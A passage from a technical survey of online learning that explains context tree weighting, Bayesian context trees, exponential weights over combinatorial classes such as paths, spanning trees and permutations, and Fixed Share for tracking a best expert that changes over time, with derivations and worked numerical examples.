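which by assumption is $\tfrac12 P_w(0s)P_w(1s)$. Adding the two contributions gives the recursion. At the root, where $s$ is empty and $k = D$, the formula is the full mixture over trees and their probabilities.

The same argument shows that the prior weights sum to 1. Before any data arrive, every $P_e$ is 1, so every $P_w$, including the one at the root, is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$.

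All the reduction in computation comes from the product of two sums. Expanding this product would give $N_{k-1}^2$ terms, one for every pair of subtrees, but the algorithm computes their total with a single multiplication.

### What the redundancy bound pays for

Compression engineers call the number of extra bits, relative to a code designed for the true source, *redundancy*. It corresponds to regret under log loss, measured in bits. Willems and colleagues prove that for every sequence of $T$ symbols, every tree $S$ of depth at most $D$ and every choice of probabilities at its leaves, the redundancy of context tree weighting is less than

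$$\Gamma_D(S) + \Big(\frac{|S|}{2}\log_2\frac{T}{|S|} + |S|\Big) + 2,$$

provided that $T \ge |S|$. The first term pays for not knowing the tree and is minus the base-2 logarithm of its prior weight. The term in brackets pays for not knowing the probabilities. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator loses at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 1$ bits at a leaf that receives $n$ symbols, and the total is largest when all leaves receive equally many. The final 2 bits pay for turning the forecasts into an actual compressed file, which a learner that only predicts doesn't need to do.

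In the example with data 010101, the split tree with its best probabilities predicts every symbol perfectly. The mixture's loss is $-\log_2 0.0513 = 4.29$ bits, compared with a bound of 4.58 bits without the coding term.

With $D = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the bound adds 9 bits for a tree with five leaves, all above depth 10, and about 32 bits for its probabilities. For the complete tree of depth 10, it adds 1,023 bits and about 2,707 bits. Because the bound holds for all trees at once, the mixture does nearly as well as whichever tree best balances fit against these added bits. Unlike the $\ln N$ bound for a finite class, this one grows with the logarithm of $T$, because the mixture must learn a real-valued probability for each leaf.

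The choice of estimator affects the loss. Laplace's older rule averages over a uniform prior on $\theta$, so it forecasts a 1 with probability $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$. On 1,000 zeros in a row it loses about 10 bits, whereas the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator loses 5.8.

Willems and colleagues show that the recursion can also use a uniform prior over trees, in which a node with $k$ levels below it stops with probability $1/N_k$ instead of $\tfrac12$. Every tree of depth up to 10 then has a prior probability of about $2^{-602}$, or 602 bits. This probability is higher than under the original prior for the complete tree but far lower for the tree with five leaves, so the original prior makes more sense when simple trees are likely to predict well.

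*Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, 2023) extends the bound to alphabets of $m$ symbols, where each leaf has $m-1$ free probabilities and each probability adds about $\tfrac12\log T$ to the loss. The paper uses an earlier theorem by Jorma Rissanen to show that no forecaster can make this added loss much smaller, even on average and even for a small fraction of the possible probabilities. These guarantees compare the learner with one fixed tree. An extension called context tree switching handles a best tree that changes over time.

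### Three conditions, and where they fail

The proof needs a prior that *factorises over the nodes*, meaning that a tree's weight is a product of separate weights for its parts. A belief that two distant leaves probably have the same probability would break this condition, because data at one leaf would change the forecasts at the other. The fair coin isn't essential. Freguglia and Paulichen (2026), in *bacontrees*, allow any prior proportional to a product of one weight per leaf, and they note that all the priors commonly used for these models have this form. Context tree weighting corresponds to a weight of $\tfrac14$ for leaves above the maximum depth and $\tfrac12$ for leaves at it.

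Each node also needs a *closed-form estimator*. If $P_e$ required a long numerical integration at every update, the recursion would still be correct but much slower.

Finally, the *data must divide among the subtrees*. A symbol that follows a 0 belongs entirely to the subtree below 0, whatever the subtree below 1 looks like. The clause game in the previous section lacks this property. One clause can involve variables from anywhere in the assignment, so the sum doesn't split into independent parts.

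Context tree weighting's method of averaging also fails for general finite-state machines, for a similar reason. Such a machine has $k$ states, a probability for the next symbol in each state, and a table that determines the next state from the current state and symbol. With binary symbols the table has $2k$ entries and $k$ choices for each, so there are $k^{2k}$ possible tables, or $10^{20}$ for ten states. The probability of the data is easy to compute for any one machine, but changing a single table entry can change which state every later symbol is counted under. The machines therefore have no fixed set of counts in common, unlike the $2^{602}$ trees, which all use the same 2,047 pairs.

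Considering only tree models can reduce accuracy. For example, no tree of finite depth is equivalent to a two-state machine that records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The last $D$ symbols never determine the machine's state, because the number of 1s before them could be even or odd.

The difficulty with finite-state machines is computational rather than statistical. Willems and colleagues report that Weinberger, Merhav and Feder had analysed a mixture over finite-state sources and found that its redundancy matched a strong lower bound. But Willems and colleagues complain that earlier work on weighting models concentrated on low redundancy and produced methods with complicated updates. The tree recursion fails for these machines, but that doesn't rule out another shortcut.

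The recursion can fail for even a modest generalisation of trees. *Sparse Markov chains* may group any recent pasts together, not just those with a common ending. For binary pasts of length 3, there are 4,140 groupings but only 26 trees. The data still divide among the groups, but a group can combine pasts from different subtrees, so the sum no longer factorises at each split. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2022) observe in *Bayesian context trees* that this lack of structure makes good models hard to find in practice.

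### Bayesian context trees

Kontoyiannis and colleagues turned context tree weighting into a general method of statistical inference. Their version handles any finite alphabet and lets the user choose the probability $\beta$ of stopping at a node. For $n$ observations from an alphabet of $m$ symbols, it takes time of order $nmD$.

Replacing the sum in the recursion with a maximum gives the most probable tree. At each node the algorithm keeps the larger of $\beta P_e(s)$ and $1-\beta$ times the product of the children's values, then follows these choices down from the root to recover the tree. This works for $\beta \ge \tfrac12$. An extension finds the $k$ most probable trees, but its simplest implementation takes time that grows like $k^m$, which limits it to small $k$.

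Drawing trees at random from the posterior turned out to be easy as well. In 2022 Kontoyiannis and colleagues called direct sampling practically impossible because there are so many trees, and they used a random walk that adds or removes one set of sibling leaves at a time. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis then found that the stored numbers already contain what a direct sampler needs. Starting at the root, it stops at node $s$ with probability

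$$\frac{\beta P_e(s)}{P_w(s)}$$

and otherwise splits the node and continues with its children. In the example with data 010101, it stops at the root with probability 0.048 and otherwise chooses the split tree. The resulting trees are independent draws from the exact posterior. In a test with 1,000 simulated observations, estimates of the best tree's posterior probability had about 60 times less variance than with the same number of steps of the random walk.

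The random walk can also fail more seriously, by getting stuck at one probable tree and never reaching another. Kontoyiannis and colleagues simulated a six-symbol sequence in which each symbol depended only on the third most recent one. After 1,850 observations, the bare root had posterior probability 0.35, and the next most probable tree, of depth 3 and with 54 leaves at that depth, had 0.24. In a million steps, the random walk never moved between these two trees, because it had to pass through a tree with posterior probability of about $3 \times 10^{-19}$. They solved this by adding jumps between the most probable trees. The direct sampler needs no such jumps because it generates each tree starting from the root, and it stops there 35% of the time.

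The same example shows why the depth limit matters. If $D$ is 1 or 2, the posterior concentrates on the bare root no matter how much data arrives, because neither of the last two symbols gives any information about the next. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis prove that the posterior weight of the smallest correct tree tends to 1 when the true tree is within the depth limit and all its probabilities are positive.

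The recursion also works with real-valued observations. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *Context-tree weighting for real-valued time series*, convert recent values into symbols, such as "below zero" and "above zero", and use the tree to choose among linear forecasting models, one per leaf. With suitable priors, each leaf's probability again has a closed form. In a simulation, the most probable tree was a single leaf after 100 observations, but the true tree had posterior probability 57% after 300 and 99.9% after 500. The method gave smaller forecasting errors than its competitors in simulated tests, even on two data sets generated by one of the competing models. Those forecasts used only the most probable tree at each step, so they are not evidence that averaging helps.

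### Results on real data

Kontoyiannis and colleagues applied the discrete method to several long sequences, including the SARS-CoV-2 genome, which has 29,903 bases. The most probable tree for this genome had depth 3 and posterior probability 0.963. They suggest that the tree may have this depth because DNA encodes amino acids in triplets of bases, although they could not verify this.

Their largest data set recorded whether a neuron in a monkey's brain fired in each of 3.9 million milliseconds. With a depth limit of 100, there are more than $2^{2^{99}}$ trees. The most probable tree had a posterior probability of only $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$, up from a prior probability of about $3 \times 10^{-61}$. All of the 50 most probable trees were close to a simple model in which the chance of firing depends on the time since the neuron last fired. The data can therefore support a clear conclusion about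 what the most probable trees have in common, even when each tree has a tiny posterior probability.

Kontoyiannis and colleagues compared the mixture's predictions with those of four other methods on simulated data, a coronavirus gene and the song of the wood pewee. The mixture's log loss was 1.2% to 4.8% lower than the runner-up's. On the birdsong, two of the other methods had infinite loss because they gave probability zero to a phrase that then occurred, which the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator never does. Sparse Markov chains also did worse than the mixture, although they include every context tree as a special case. Kontoyiannis and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on a single, often poor, choice of model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the mixture kept learning during the test while the other methods stopped after training.

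Software for these methods is freely available. Kontoyiannis and colleagues provide the BCT package for the statistical language R, and Freguglia and Paulichen's bacontrees package adds custom priors and support for several independent sequences. Bacontrees stores one maximal tree and represents each candidate tree by marking some of its nodes as active, which lets all candidates share counts. On a test sequence of 500 binary symbols, the two packages computed the same log probability for the full mixture, −292.893. On another data set, bacontrees computed an exact posterior probability of 0.957 for the most probable tree, while its random-walk sampler estimated 0.952.

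## When can exponential weights run over paths, subsets and permutations?

Context tree weighting is fast because a tree's weight is a product over its leaves. Many other large classes also have weights that are products. Suppose each hypothesis $h$ is a set of components, as a route is a set of streets, and its loss in every round is the sum of its components' losses. If $L_t(e)$ is the total loss of component $e$ so far, then exponential weights with a uniform prior gives $h$ a weight proportional to

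$$e^{-\eta \sum_{e \in h} L_t(e)} = \prod_{e \in h} b_e, \qquad b_e = e^{-\eta L_t(e)}.$$

The learner therefore needs to store only one number $b_e$ per component. It still has to find the normalising sum,

$$Z = \sum_h \prod_{e \in h} b_e,$$

and whether this sum has a shortcut depends on which sets of components count as hypotheses.

### Paths

A driver who crosses a grid of 20 by 20 blocks every morning, always heading north or east, can choose among about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ routes, but the grid has only 840 street segments. *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2003) showed how to run multiplicative updates over all the paths in a directed graph like this one.

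Let $Z(v)$ be the total weight of all paths from junction $v$ to the destination. It is 1 at the destination. Every other path from $v$ consists of one segment followed by a path from the next junction, so

$$Z(v) = \sum_{v \to u} b_{vu}\,Z(u).$$

The recursion works backwards from the destination with one multiplication per segment, 840 in total, and its value at the start is the normalising sum. Before any losses, every $b_{vu}$ is 1, so the recursion counts the routes.

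The driver can use the same sums to draw a route with probability exactly proportional to its weight. At junction $v$, the driver goes to $u$ with probability $b_{vu}Z(u)/Z(v)$. When we multiply these probabilities along a route, the intermediate sums cancel, which leaves the route's weight divided by $Z$. To find the probability of using a segment, we also need $F(v)$, the total weight of all paths from the start to $v$, which a forward pass computes in the same way. The probability of using the segment from $v$ to $u$ is then $F(v)\,b_{vu}\,Z(u)/Z$.

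A grid of 2 by 2 blocks has six routes. Suppose past delays have halved the weight of the segment leading east from the centre. The backward sums are 1.5 at the centre, 2.5 at the two junctions next to the start, and 5 at the start. The driver sets off in each direction with probability $1/2$, continues to the centre with probability $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, and turns east there with probability $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. The driver therefore takes the slow segment with probability 0.2, down from $1/3$ before the delays.

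If each segment's loss is between 0 and 1, a route on the large grid can lose up to 40 per trip, so the regret bound is 40 times the bound for route losses between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 mornings, the larger bound is about 14,300, or 1.4 per trip.

The recursion requires a graph without cycles so that it can compute each junction's sum before using it at another junction. Junctions can represent things other than places. For example, a sequence of experts, one for each round, is also a path, which helps a learner follow the best expert when it changes.

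### Subsets and spanning trees

An editor who chooses 10 of 100 articles for a front page has about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ options. If the loss of a selection is the sum of its articles' losses, the normalising sum is an *elementary symmetric polynomial*, the sum of the products $b_{i_1} \cdots b_{i_k}$ over all sets of $k$ different components. Let $E(j,h)$ be the total weight of all sets of $h$ components taken from the first $j$. Such a set either omits component $j$ or includes it, so

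$$E(j,h) = E(j-1,h) + b_j\,E(j-1,h-1).$$

Filling in the table for 100 articles and sets of up to 10 takes about 1,000 steps. This is the same recursion as for paths, with each table entry as a junction and each decision to omit or include an article as a segment. If the editor may choose any number of articles, the sum factorises into $\prod_j (1+b_j)$, and the learner can decide on each article independently.

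Spanning trees need a different shortcut. A *spanning tree* of a network connects all its nodes without forming a loop, and a complete network of $n$ nodes has $n^{n-2}$ of them. For 20 nodes, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ trees made from 190 possible links. Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen note in *Hedging Structured Concepts* that the Matrix-Tree Theorem makes exponential weights efficient for this class. Let $b_{ij}$ be the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, and let a tree's weight be the product of its link weights. We build an $n \times n$ matrix with $-b_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ for $i \neq j$. The $i$th diagonal entry is the sum of the weights of the links at node $i$. After we delete one row and the matching column, the determinant of the remaining matrix equals the total weight of all spanning trees.

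For a triangle whose links have weights 1, 1 and $1/2$, each tree leaves out one link, so the sum is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2$. Deleting the node where the two links of weight 1 meet gives

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = 2.25 - 0.25 = 2.$$

For 20 nodes the learner needs the determinant of a $19 \times 19$ matrix, which takes a few thousand arithmetic steps. Unlike the path recursion, this calculation relies on subtraction to cancel the terms that don't correspond to trees.

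### Probabilities from sums, and strategies for games

Any method for computing $Z$ also gives the probability of each component. Setting $b_e$ to 0 removes every hypothesis that uses $e$, so

$$P(e) = 1 - \frac{Z(\text{with } b_e = 0)}{Z}.$$

In the triangle, removing the link with weight $1/2$ reduces the sum from 2 to 1, so the learner uses this link with probability $1/2$. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) build a general algorithm on this identity in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*. For $d$ components, the algorithm evaluates the sum $d+1$ times per round and reproduces exponential weights over all hypotheses exactly. They call the sum a *kernel* because it is also an inner product of two vectors with one entry per hypothesis. For some classes, most of the computation can be shared between evaluations. For subsets of size $k$, for instance, computing all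 $d$ probabilities takes time of order $d \cdot \min(k, d-k)$.

Their main application is games with several moves and hidden information. A strategy for such a game specifies an action for every situation the player may face, so the number of strategies can be exponential in the size of the game. In Kuhn poker, each player receives one card from a deck of three. The first player checks or raises, and after a check followed by an opponent's raise, folds or calls. The player thus has three plans for each card and 27 strategies overall. Their total weight is

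$$Z = \prod_{\text{cards}} \big(b_{\text{raise}} + b_{\text{check}}(b_{\text{fold}} + b_{\text{call}})\big),$$

where each card has its own four values of $b$. With 52 different cards there would be about $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ strategies but only 208 numbers to store. As in context tree weighting, the recursion alternates sums and products, adding over the player's own choices and multiplying over what the player may observe.

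Farina and colleagues prove that a round takes time linear in the size of the player's decision tree, although working with whole strategies was commonly believed to be impractical. Regret guarantees for ordinary experts then also apply to these games. For payoffs between 0 and 1, regret is of order $\sqrt{T \|Q\|_1 \ln A}$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions at any decision and $\|Q\|_1$ measures how many actions a strategy can specify. The bounds for earlier linear-time methods grew in proportion to $\|Q\|_1$ instead of its square root.

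An "optimistic" version uses the latest loss as a forecast of the next one. If all players use it, each player's regret grows no faster than $\log^4 T$, compared with $T^{1/4}$ for earlier methods. In tests on Kuhn poker and the larger Leduc poker with three and four players, its regret levelled off, while the regret of two versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard approach to solving such games, did not. But the highest of four learning rates made play diverge in three-player Leduc poker.

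### Permutations and conjunctions

Additive losses are not enough to make the sum tractable. Helmbold and Warmuth (2009), in *Learning Permutations with Exponential Weights*, consider an airline that assigns $n$ planes to $n$ routes each day. A component is the assignment of one plane to one route, so there are $n^2$ components and $n!$ hypotheses. The normalising sum is

$$Z = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{i=1}^n b_{i,\pi(i)},$$

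the permanent of the matrix of weights. The determinant has the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. Elimination computes a determinant quickly, but the permanent is #P-hard.

We can try to use the path recursion by assigning the planes one at a time. The total weight of the remaining assignments depends on which routes are already taken, so the graph needs a junction for every set of routes. With 20 planes, it has about a million junctions and 10 million segments, far fewer than the $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ permutations, but with 100 planes it has $2^{100}$ junctions. The weights are products in both problems, but the airline has to keep track of every route it has filled, while a driver only needs to know the current junction. Random sampling can approximate the permanent, but it takes considerable time.

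Other classes lack even the product form. Winnow, a relative of exponential weights, keeps a weight for every yes/no feature of an example and predicts "yes" if the total weight of the true features is above a threshold. After wrongly predicting "no", it multiplies the weights of the true features by a constant, and after wrongly predicting "yes", it divides them by the same constant. Its mistake bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so we could give it a feature for every *monotone conjunction*, such as "$x_1$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$". With 100 variables there are about $2^{100}$ conjunctions. If the correct answer is "yes" exactly when at least one of five particular conjunctions is true, Winnow makes at most about 1,500 mistakes with suitable settings.

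Khardon, Roth and Servedio (2011), in *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms*, prove that computing Winnow's predictions in this setting is #P-hard. They start from a negation-free formula with clauses such as ($y_1$ or $y_2$). They pair each variable $y_i$ with a variable $x_i$, and each truth assignment with the conjunction of the $x_i$ whose $y_i$ is true. For the clause ($y_1$ or $y_2$), they show Winnow an example labelled "no" in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false and the other paired $x_i$ are true. The conjunctions true in this example are those containing neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$, which correspond exactly to the assignments that violate the clause.

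Additional variables make Winnow wrongly predict "yes", so it reduces the weights of all these conjunctions. Repeating this for every clause pushes the weight of each violating assignment close to 0 and leaves the satisfying assignments at 1, so the total weight is almost exactly the number of satisfying assignments. Further examples adjust the weights so that Winnow's prediction on a final example shows whether this number is at least $K$, for any chosen $K$. Computing even the yes/no prediction is therefore #P-hard. The product form fails because each update depends on whether *all* the variables in a conjunction are true, which can't be written as a sum of separate effects.

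The Perceptron, which adds to and subtracts from its weights instead of multiplying them, is easy to run over the same features. Computing its predictions only requires counting the monotone conjunctions that two examples both satisfy, and there are $2^m$ of these if the examples have $m$ true variables in common. But Khardon and colleagues show that the Perceptron can make exponentially many mistakes, even when the target is the conjunction of all the variables. Winnow learns quickly, but its predictions are hard to compute. These results don't rule out another learner that learns quickly and has predictions that are easy to compute.

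### Keeping only the average

For permutations, a learner can avoid the sum. With additive losses, the airline's expected loss depends only on the $n \times n$ matrix $W$ whose entry $W_{ij}$ is the probability of assigning plane $i$ to route $j$, so the learner can store only $W$ instead of the full distribution. Helmbold and Warmuth's algorithm, PermELearn, starts with every entry equal to $1/n$ and does the following in each round.

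1. It writes $W$ as a weighted average of at most $n^2 - 2n + 2$ permutations and draws one of them. To find the average, it repeatedly picks a permutation that uses only positive entries of $W$ and subtracts as large a multiple of it as possible, which turns at least one more entry into 0.
2. After seeing the losses, it multiplies each $W_{ij}$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_{ij}}$, where $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss for assigning plane $i$ to route $j$.
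3. The rows and columns no longer sum to 1, so it rescales all the rows, then all the columns, and repeats until both are close to 1. This procedure is called *Sinkhorn balancing*.

PermELearn's probabilities differ from those of exponential weights. Suppose there are two planes and two routes, and past losses have left one plane-route pair with a weight of 1 and the other three with a weight of $1/2$. One permutation then has weight $1 \times \tfrac12$ and the other $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, so exponential weights gives them probabilities $2/3$ and $1/3$. PermELearn gives them about 0.59 and 0.41.

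It nevertheless has a better regret bound than the standard one for exponential weights. The proof measures the distance from the best permutation $U$ to the learner's matrix by the relative entropy

$$\Delta(U,W) = \sum_{i,j}\Big(U_{ij}\ln\frac{U_{ij}}{W_{ij}} + W_{ij} - U_{ij}\Big),$$

which starts at $n \ln n$. In each round, step 2 reduces this distance by at least

$$(1-e^{-\eta})\cdot(\text{learner's expected loss}) - \eta\cdot(\text{loss of } U).$$

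Balancing is a projection onto the set of matrices whose rows and columns sum to 1. Since $U$ belongs to this set, the projection can only bring the learner closer to it. Adding up over all rounds, and using the fact that the distance is never negative, gives

$$\text{total expected loss} \le \frac{n\ln n + \eta L_{\text{best}}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

With a well-chosen $\eta$, regret is at most $\sqrt{2\tilde L\,n\ln n} + n\ln n$, where $\tilde L$ is a known upper bound on the best permutation's total loss. For 20 planes and $\tilde L = 1{,}000$, this bound is about 406, compared with about 2,150 for the standard exponential weights bound. Helmbold and Warmuth prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

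Exact balancing can take infinitely many steps, but stopping once every row and column sums to within $1/(3Tn^3)$ of 1 adds at most 1 to the total loss over $T$ rounds. The whole calculation then takes time of order $T n^6 \log(Tn)$, which is polynomial but slow for large $n$.

### Component Hedge

Koolen and colleagues' *Component Hedge* extends this approach to other classes. The learner stores the probability of using each component, multiplies these probabilities by exponential factors, and projects the result onto the set of averages of hypotheses in the class. It then writes the new average as a mixture of a few hypotheses and draws one. The projection is efficient only if the set of averages can be described with polynomially many linear constraints.

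Paths in a graph with cycles have no such description unless the NP-hard problem of finding the longest path can be solved efficiently. The learner can instead use the larger set of all ways to send one unit of flow from the start to the destination. A flow may contain cycles, but the learner can remove them without increasing its loss because no segment has a negative loss. Component Hedge therefore handles road networks where the backward recursion doesn't apply.

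If every hypothesis has $U$ of the $d$ components and the class treats all components alike, the regret bound is

$$\sqrt{2\tilde L\,U\ln(d/U)} + U\ln(d/U).$$

The general bound for exponential weights replaces $\ln(d/U)$ with $\ln N$, which makes it larger by a factor of about $\sqrt U$. For the editor choosing 10 of 100 articles, with $\tilde L = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 1,086, compared with 238 for Component Hedge. Much of this gap comes from the proof. Koolen and colleagues show that, for subsets, only one component has a loss in each round in the worst case for exponential weights, which lowers its bound to about 277. The same argument works for undirected spanning trees but not for permutations or directed trees. They knew of no class where exponential weights was clearly worse, and note that it usually runs faster than Component Hedge. Perturbed optimisation, which only has to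 find the best hypothesis for randomly altered losses, also tends to be faster, but its general regret bound is weaker.

Matching lower bounds, up to constant factors, also hold for subsets, permutations and spanning trees. In the proof, the adversary picks hypotheses that share no components, such as the $n$ cyclic shifts of a permutation, and assigns the same loss to every component within a hypothesis. These hypotheses then behave like ordinary experts with losses between 0 and $U$, so the known lower bound for experts applies.

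These results are consistent with *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings*, which reports that exponential weights are near-optimal. That paper assumes a limit only on each hypothesis's total loss, whereas Koolen and colleagues limit each component's loss separately, which gives the adversary fewer options.

### Losses that are not additive

PermELearn can use any loss that is a sum over individual assignments, such as the number of items in the wrong position or the total distance of the items from their correct positions. It can't use the number of pairs in the wrong order, because its matrix $W$ doesn't determine the expected value of that loss. For example, with three items, one learner might choose uniformly at random among the correct order and its two rotations, which have 0, 2 and 2 pairs in the wrong order. Another might choose uniformly among the three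 orders that result from swapping two items, which have 1, 1 and 3. Both learners put each item in each position with probability $1/3$, so they have the same $W$, but the expected number of wrong pairs is $4/3$ for the first and $5/3$ for the second.

PermELearn and Component Hedge can't supply the Bayesian mixture's forecasts under log loss, because they never compute the total probability of the data under the mixture. Their guarantees cover the expected loss of a random draw when losses are additive. The sums for paths, subsets and trees do give the data's total probability under the exact mixture, if each hypothesis's probability for the data is a product over its components.

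Sometimes a larger graph makes a loss additive again. If left turns take extra time, the driver can treat each pair of consecutive segments as one component. If a delay occurs only when a route uses two particular distant segments, the graph needs at most two copies of each junction, one for routes that have used the earlier segment and one for routes that have not. With $m$ such delays, it may need $2^m$ copies of each junction.

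## How can a learner follow a best expert that changes?

The regret bounds so far compare the learner with one expert over the whole record. If conditions change, even the best single expert may do badly. For example, years of prices may give a portfolio manager a good estimate of risk in a calm market, but after a crash the last few weeks may give a better one. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) treats each length of price history as an expert and compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches at most a set number of times. Regret against such sequences is called *tracking regret*.

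With $N$ experts, $T$ rounds and exactly $k$ switches, there are

$$\binom{T-1}{k}\,N\,(N-1)^k$$

sequences, because we choose when the switches happen, which expert comes first, and a different expert after each switch. For 10 experts, 1,000 rounds and 5 switches, that is about $4.8 \times 10^{18}$. A uniform mixture over all of them would have a total log loss at most 43.0 nats above that of the best sequence, but we can't compute it one sequence at a time.

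### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced Fixed Share, an algorithm that needs only one weight per expert. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, derive Fixed Share as an exact Bayesian mixture over sequences of experts. The prior draws the first expert uniformly at random. Before each later round, it keeps the current expert with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise draws again from all $N$. All $N^T$ possible sequences have positive weight, but those with few switches have much more when $\alpha$ is small.

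Let $W_t(i)$ be the total weight of all sequences that use expert $i$ in round $t$, counting each sequence's prior weight times the probability it gave to the earlier outcomes. Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives to the outcome of round $t$. A sequence that uses expert $j$ in the next round either stayed with $j$ or drew it afresh, so

$$W_{t+1}(j) = (1-\alpha)\,W_t(j)\,p_t(j) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} W_t(i)\,p_t(i).$$

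This is the path sum of the previous section, computed forwards through a graph with $N$ junctions for each round. It is exact because the prior for the next expert depends only on the current one, so the learner can add up the weights of all sequences that use the same expert in round $t$. The last sum is the same for every $j$, so the work per round is proportional to $N$ instead of $N^2$. In the example, the learner updates 10 weights 1,000 times.

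In Fixed Share, the learner does an ordinary Bayesian update, normalises the weights, then takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each expert's weight and divides the total equally among all $N$ experts. Every expert therefore keeps a weight of at least $\alpha/N$. Suppose one of two experts gives each outcome a probability of 0.9 for 50 rounds while the other gives it 0.1, and then they swap. An ordinary mixture needs another 50 rounds to bring the two weights level. With $\alpha = 0.01$, Fixed Share gives most of the weight to the newly better expert after 3 rounds.

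The regret bound follows from the prior, as for any mixture. A sequence with $k$ switches has prior weight at least $N^{-(k+1)}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}$, so

$$\text{tracking regret} \le (k+1)\ln N + k\ln\frac1\alpha + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The first term is the loss from having to identify an expert in each of the $k+1$ segments. The second comes from the switches, and the third from the rounds in which a switch could have happened but didn't. With 5 switches in 1,000 rounds, the best choice is $\alpha = 5/999$, which makes the terms 13.8, 26.5 and 5.0 nats. Their total, 45.3, is 2.3 nats more than the bound for the uniform mixture. But if the learner sets $\alpha$ to 0.05, the third term grows to 51 and the total to about 80.

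For losses between 0 and 1, the learner replaces $p_t(i)$ with $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$ and follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights. The exponential weights bound then applies with 45.3 in place of $\ln N$. Over 1,000 rounds with the best learning rate, this bound is about 150, compared with 34 against a single best expert.

### An unknown switching rate

The learner rarely knows in advance how many switches to expect, so it could let the switching rate $\alpha$ fall over time. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) prove in *Context Tree Switching* that a rate of $1/t$ in round $t$ keeps tracking regret under log loss to at most $(k+1)(\ln N + \ln T)$, without any tuning. The learner could also average over all values of $\alpha$, using the same prior as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. Koolen and de Rooij show that this adds at most $\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln T$ to the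 regret of the best fixed rate, but the recursion requires a separate set of weights for every possible number of past switches. Averaging over about $\sqrt T$ well-chosen rates takes less computation and is almost as accurate, though in the original version of this method the learner must know $T$ in advance.

| Switching rate | Bound in the example (nats) | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5/999 | 45.3 | $N$ |
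| $1/t$ | 55.3 | $N$ |
| Average over all rates | 49.4 | $Nt$ |
| Average over $\sqrt T$ rates | 49.4 plus a constant | $N\sqrt T$ |

With a switching rate of $1/t$, the regret bound keeps growing even after the last switch. This is a drawback in model selection, where a simple model often predicts best at first and a more complex one predicts best from then on once there are enough data. Koolen and de Rooij therefore also analyse rates that fall slightly faster, so that the prior gives positive probability to no further switches. If all five switches in the example happen within the first 100 rounds, the bound with such a rate is about 53 nats however long the sequence continues, compared with 97 nats after a million rounds with a rate of $1/t$.

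The uniform redraw also ignores any relationship between experts. If the experts are polynomials of different degrees, a switch from degree 10 to degree 11 is more plausible than one to degree 1,000. Arbitrary switching probabilities would raise the work per round to $N^2$, but Koolen and de Rooij show that the work stays proportional to $N$ if the probability of a switch falls geometrically with the distance between experts.

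### Context tree switching

Context tree weighting can use the same idea at each node. Its standard recursion assumes that one choice, leaf or split, is right for the whole sequence, but a small tree often predicts better early on and a larger one later. Veness and colleagues replace the equal-weight average of the two choices with a mixture that can switch between them. Each node stores a weight for each choice and updates both in constant time, so a new symbol still changes only $D+1$ nodes. The root then holds a mixture over sequences of trees rather than single trees.

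The first switching rate tried in "Context Tree Switching" was based on the number of symbols seen at each node, and it performed poorly. Using $1/n$ at every node, where $n$ is the current length of the whole sequence, worked much better. The paper's redundancy bound against a fixed tree of depth $d$ is $(d+1)\log_2 n$ bits larger than the bound for context tree weighting. For a tree with five leaves and depth 3, and 10,000 symbols, this raises the bound from about 41 to 95 bits. Both figures leave out the 2 bits for coding.

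In 2011, Veness and colleagues tested the method on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compression programs. The basic version with switching produced smaller files than basic context tree weighting in 14 of 18 cases. The largest reduction was about 7% and the largest increase about 1.5%. An enhanced version with switching averaged 1.93 bits per byte, compared with 1.99 for the best available version of context tree weighting and 1.89 for DEPLUMP, the strongest program in the comparison. The basic versions give better evidence of the effect of switching, because the enhanced programs also differed in their estimators and tree depth.

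### Returning to a few earlier experts

Fixed Share loses information about which experts did well in the past. Suppose there are a million experts, and the best sequence has 100 segments in 10,000 rounds but uses only three different experts. The bound for Fixed Share is about 1,937 nats, of which 1,382 come from picking one expert out of a million 100 times. For a mixture over only the sequences that use three experts, the bound would be about 702 nats: 40 to identify the three, 110 to choose among them in each segment and 552 for the times of the switches.

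Yoav Freund asked whether an efficient algorithm could come close to this. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth note in *Putting Bayes to sleep* that computing the exact mixture is NP-hard. The forward recursion would have to track which experts each sequence had already used, and there are about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose three experts from a million.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, solved Freund's problem with a small change to Fixed Share. Instead of dividing the shared weight equally, the learner divides it according to the experts' past weights. In the simplest version,

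$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,v_t + \alpha\cdot\frac1t\sum_{q=0}^{t-1} v_q,$$

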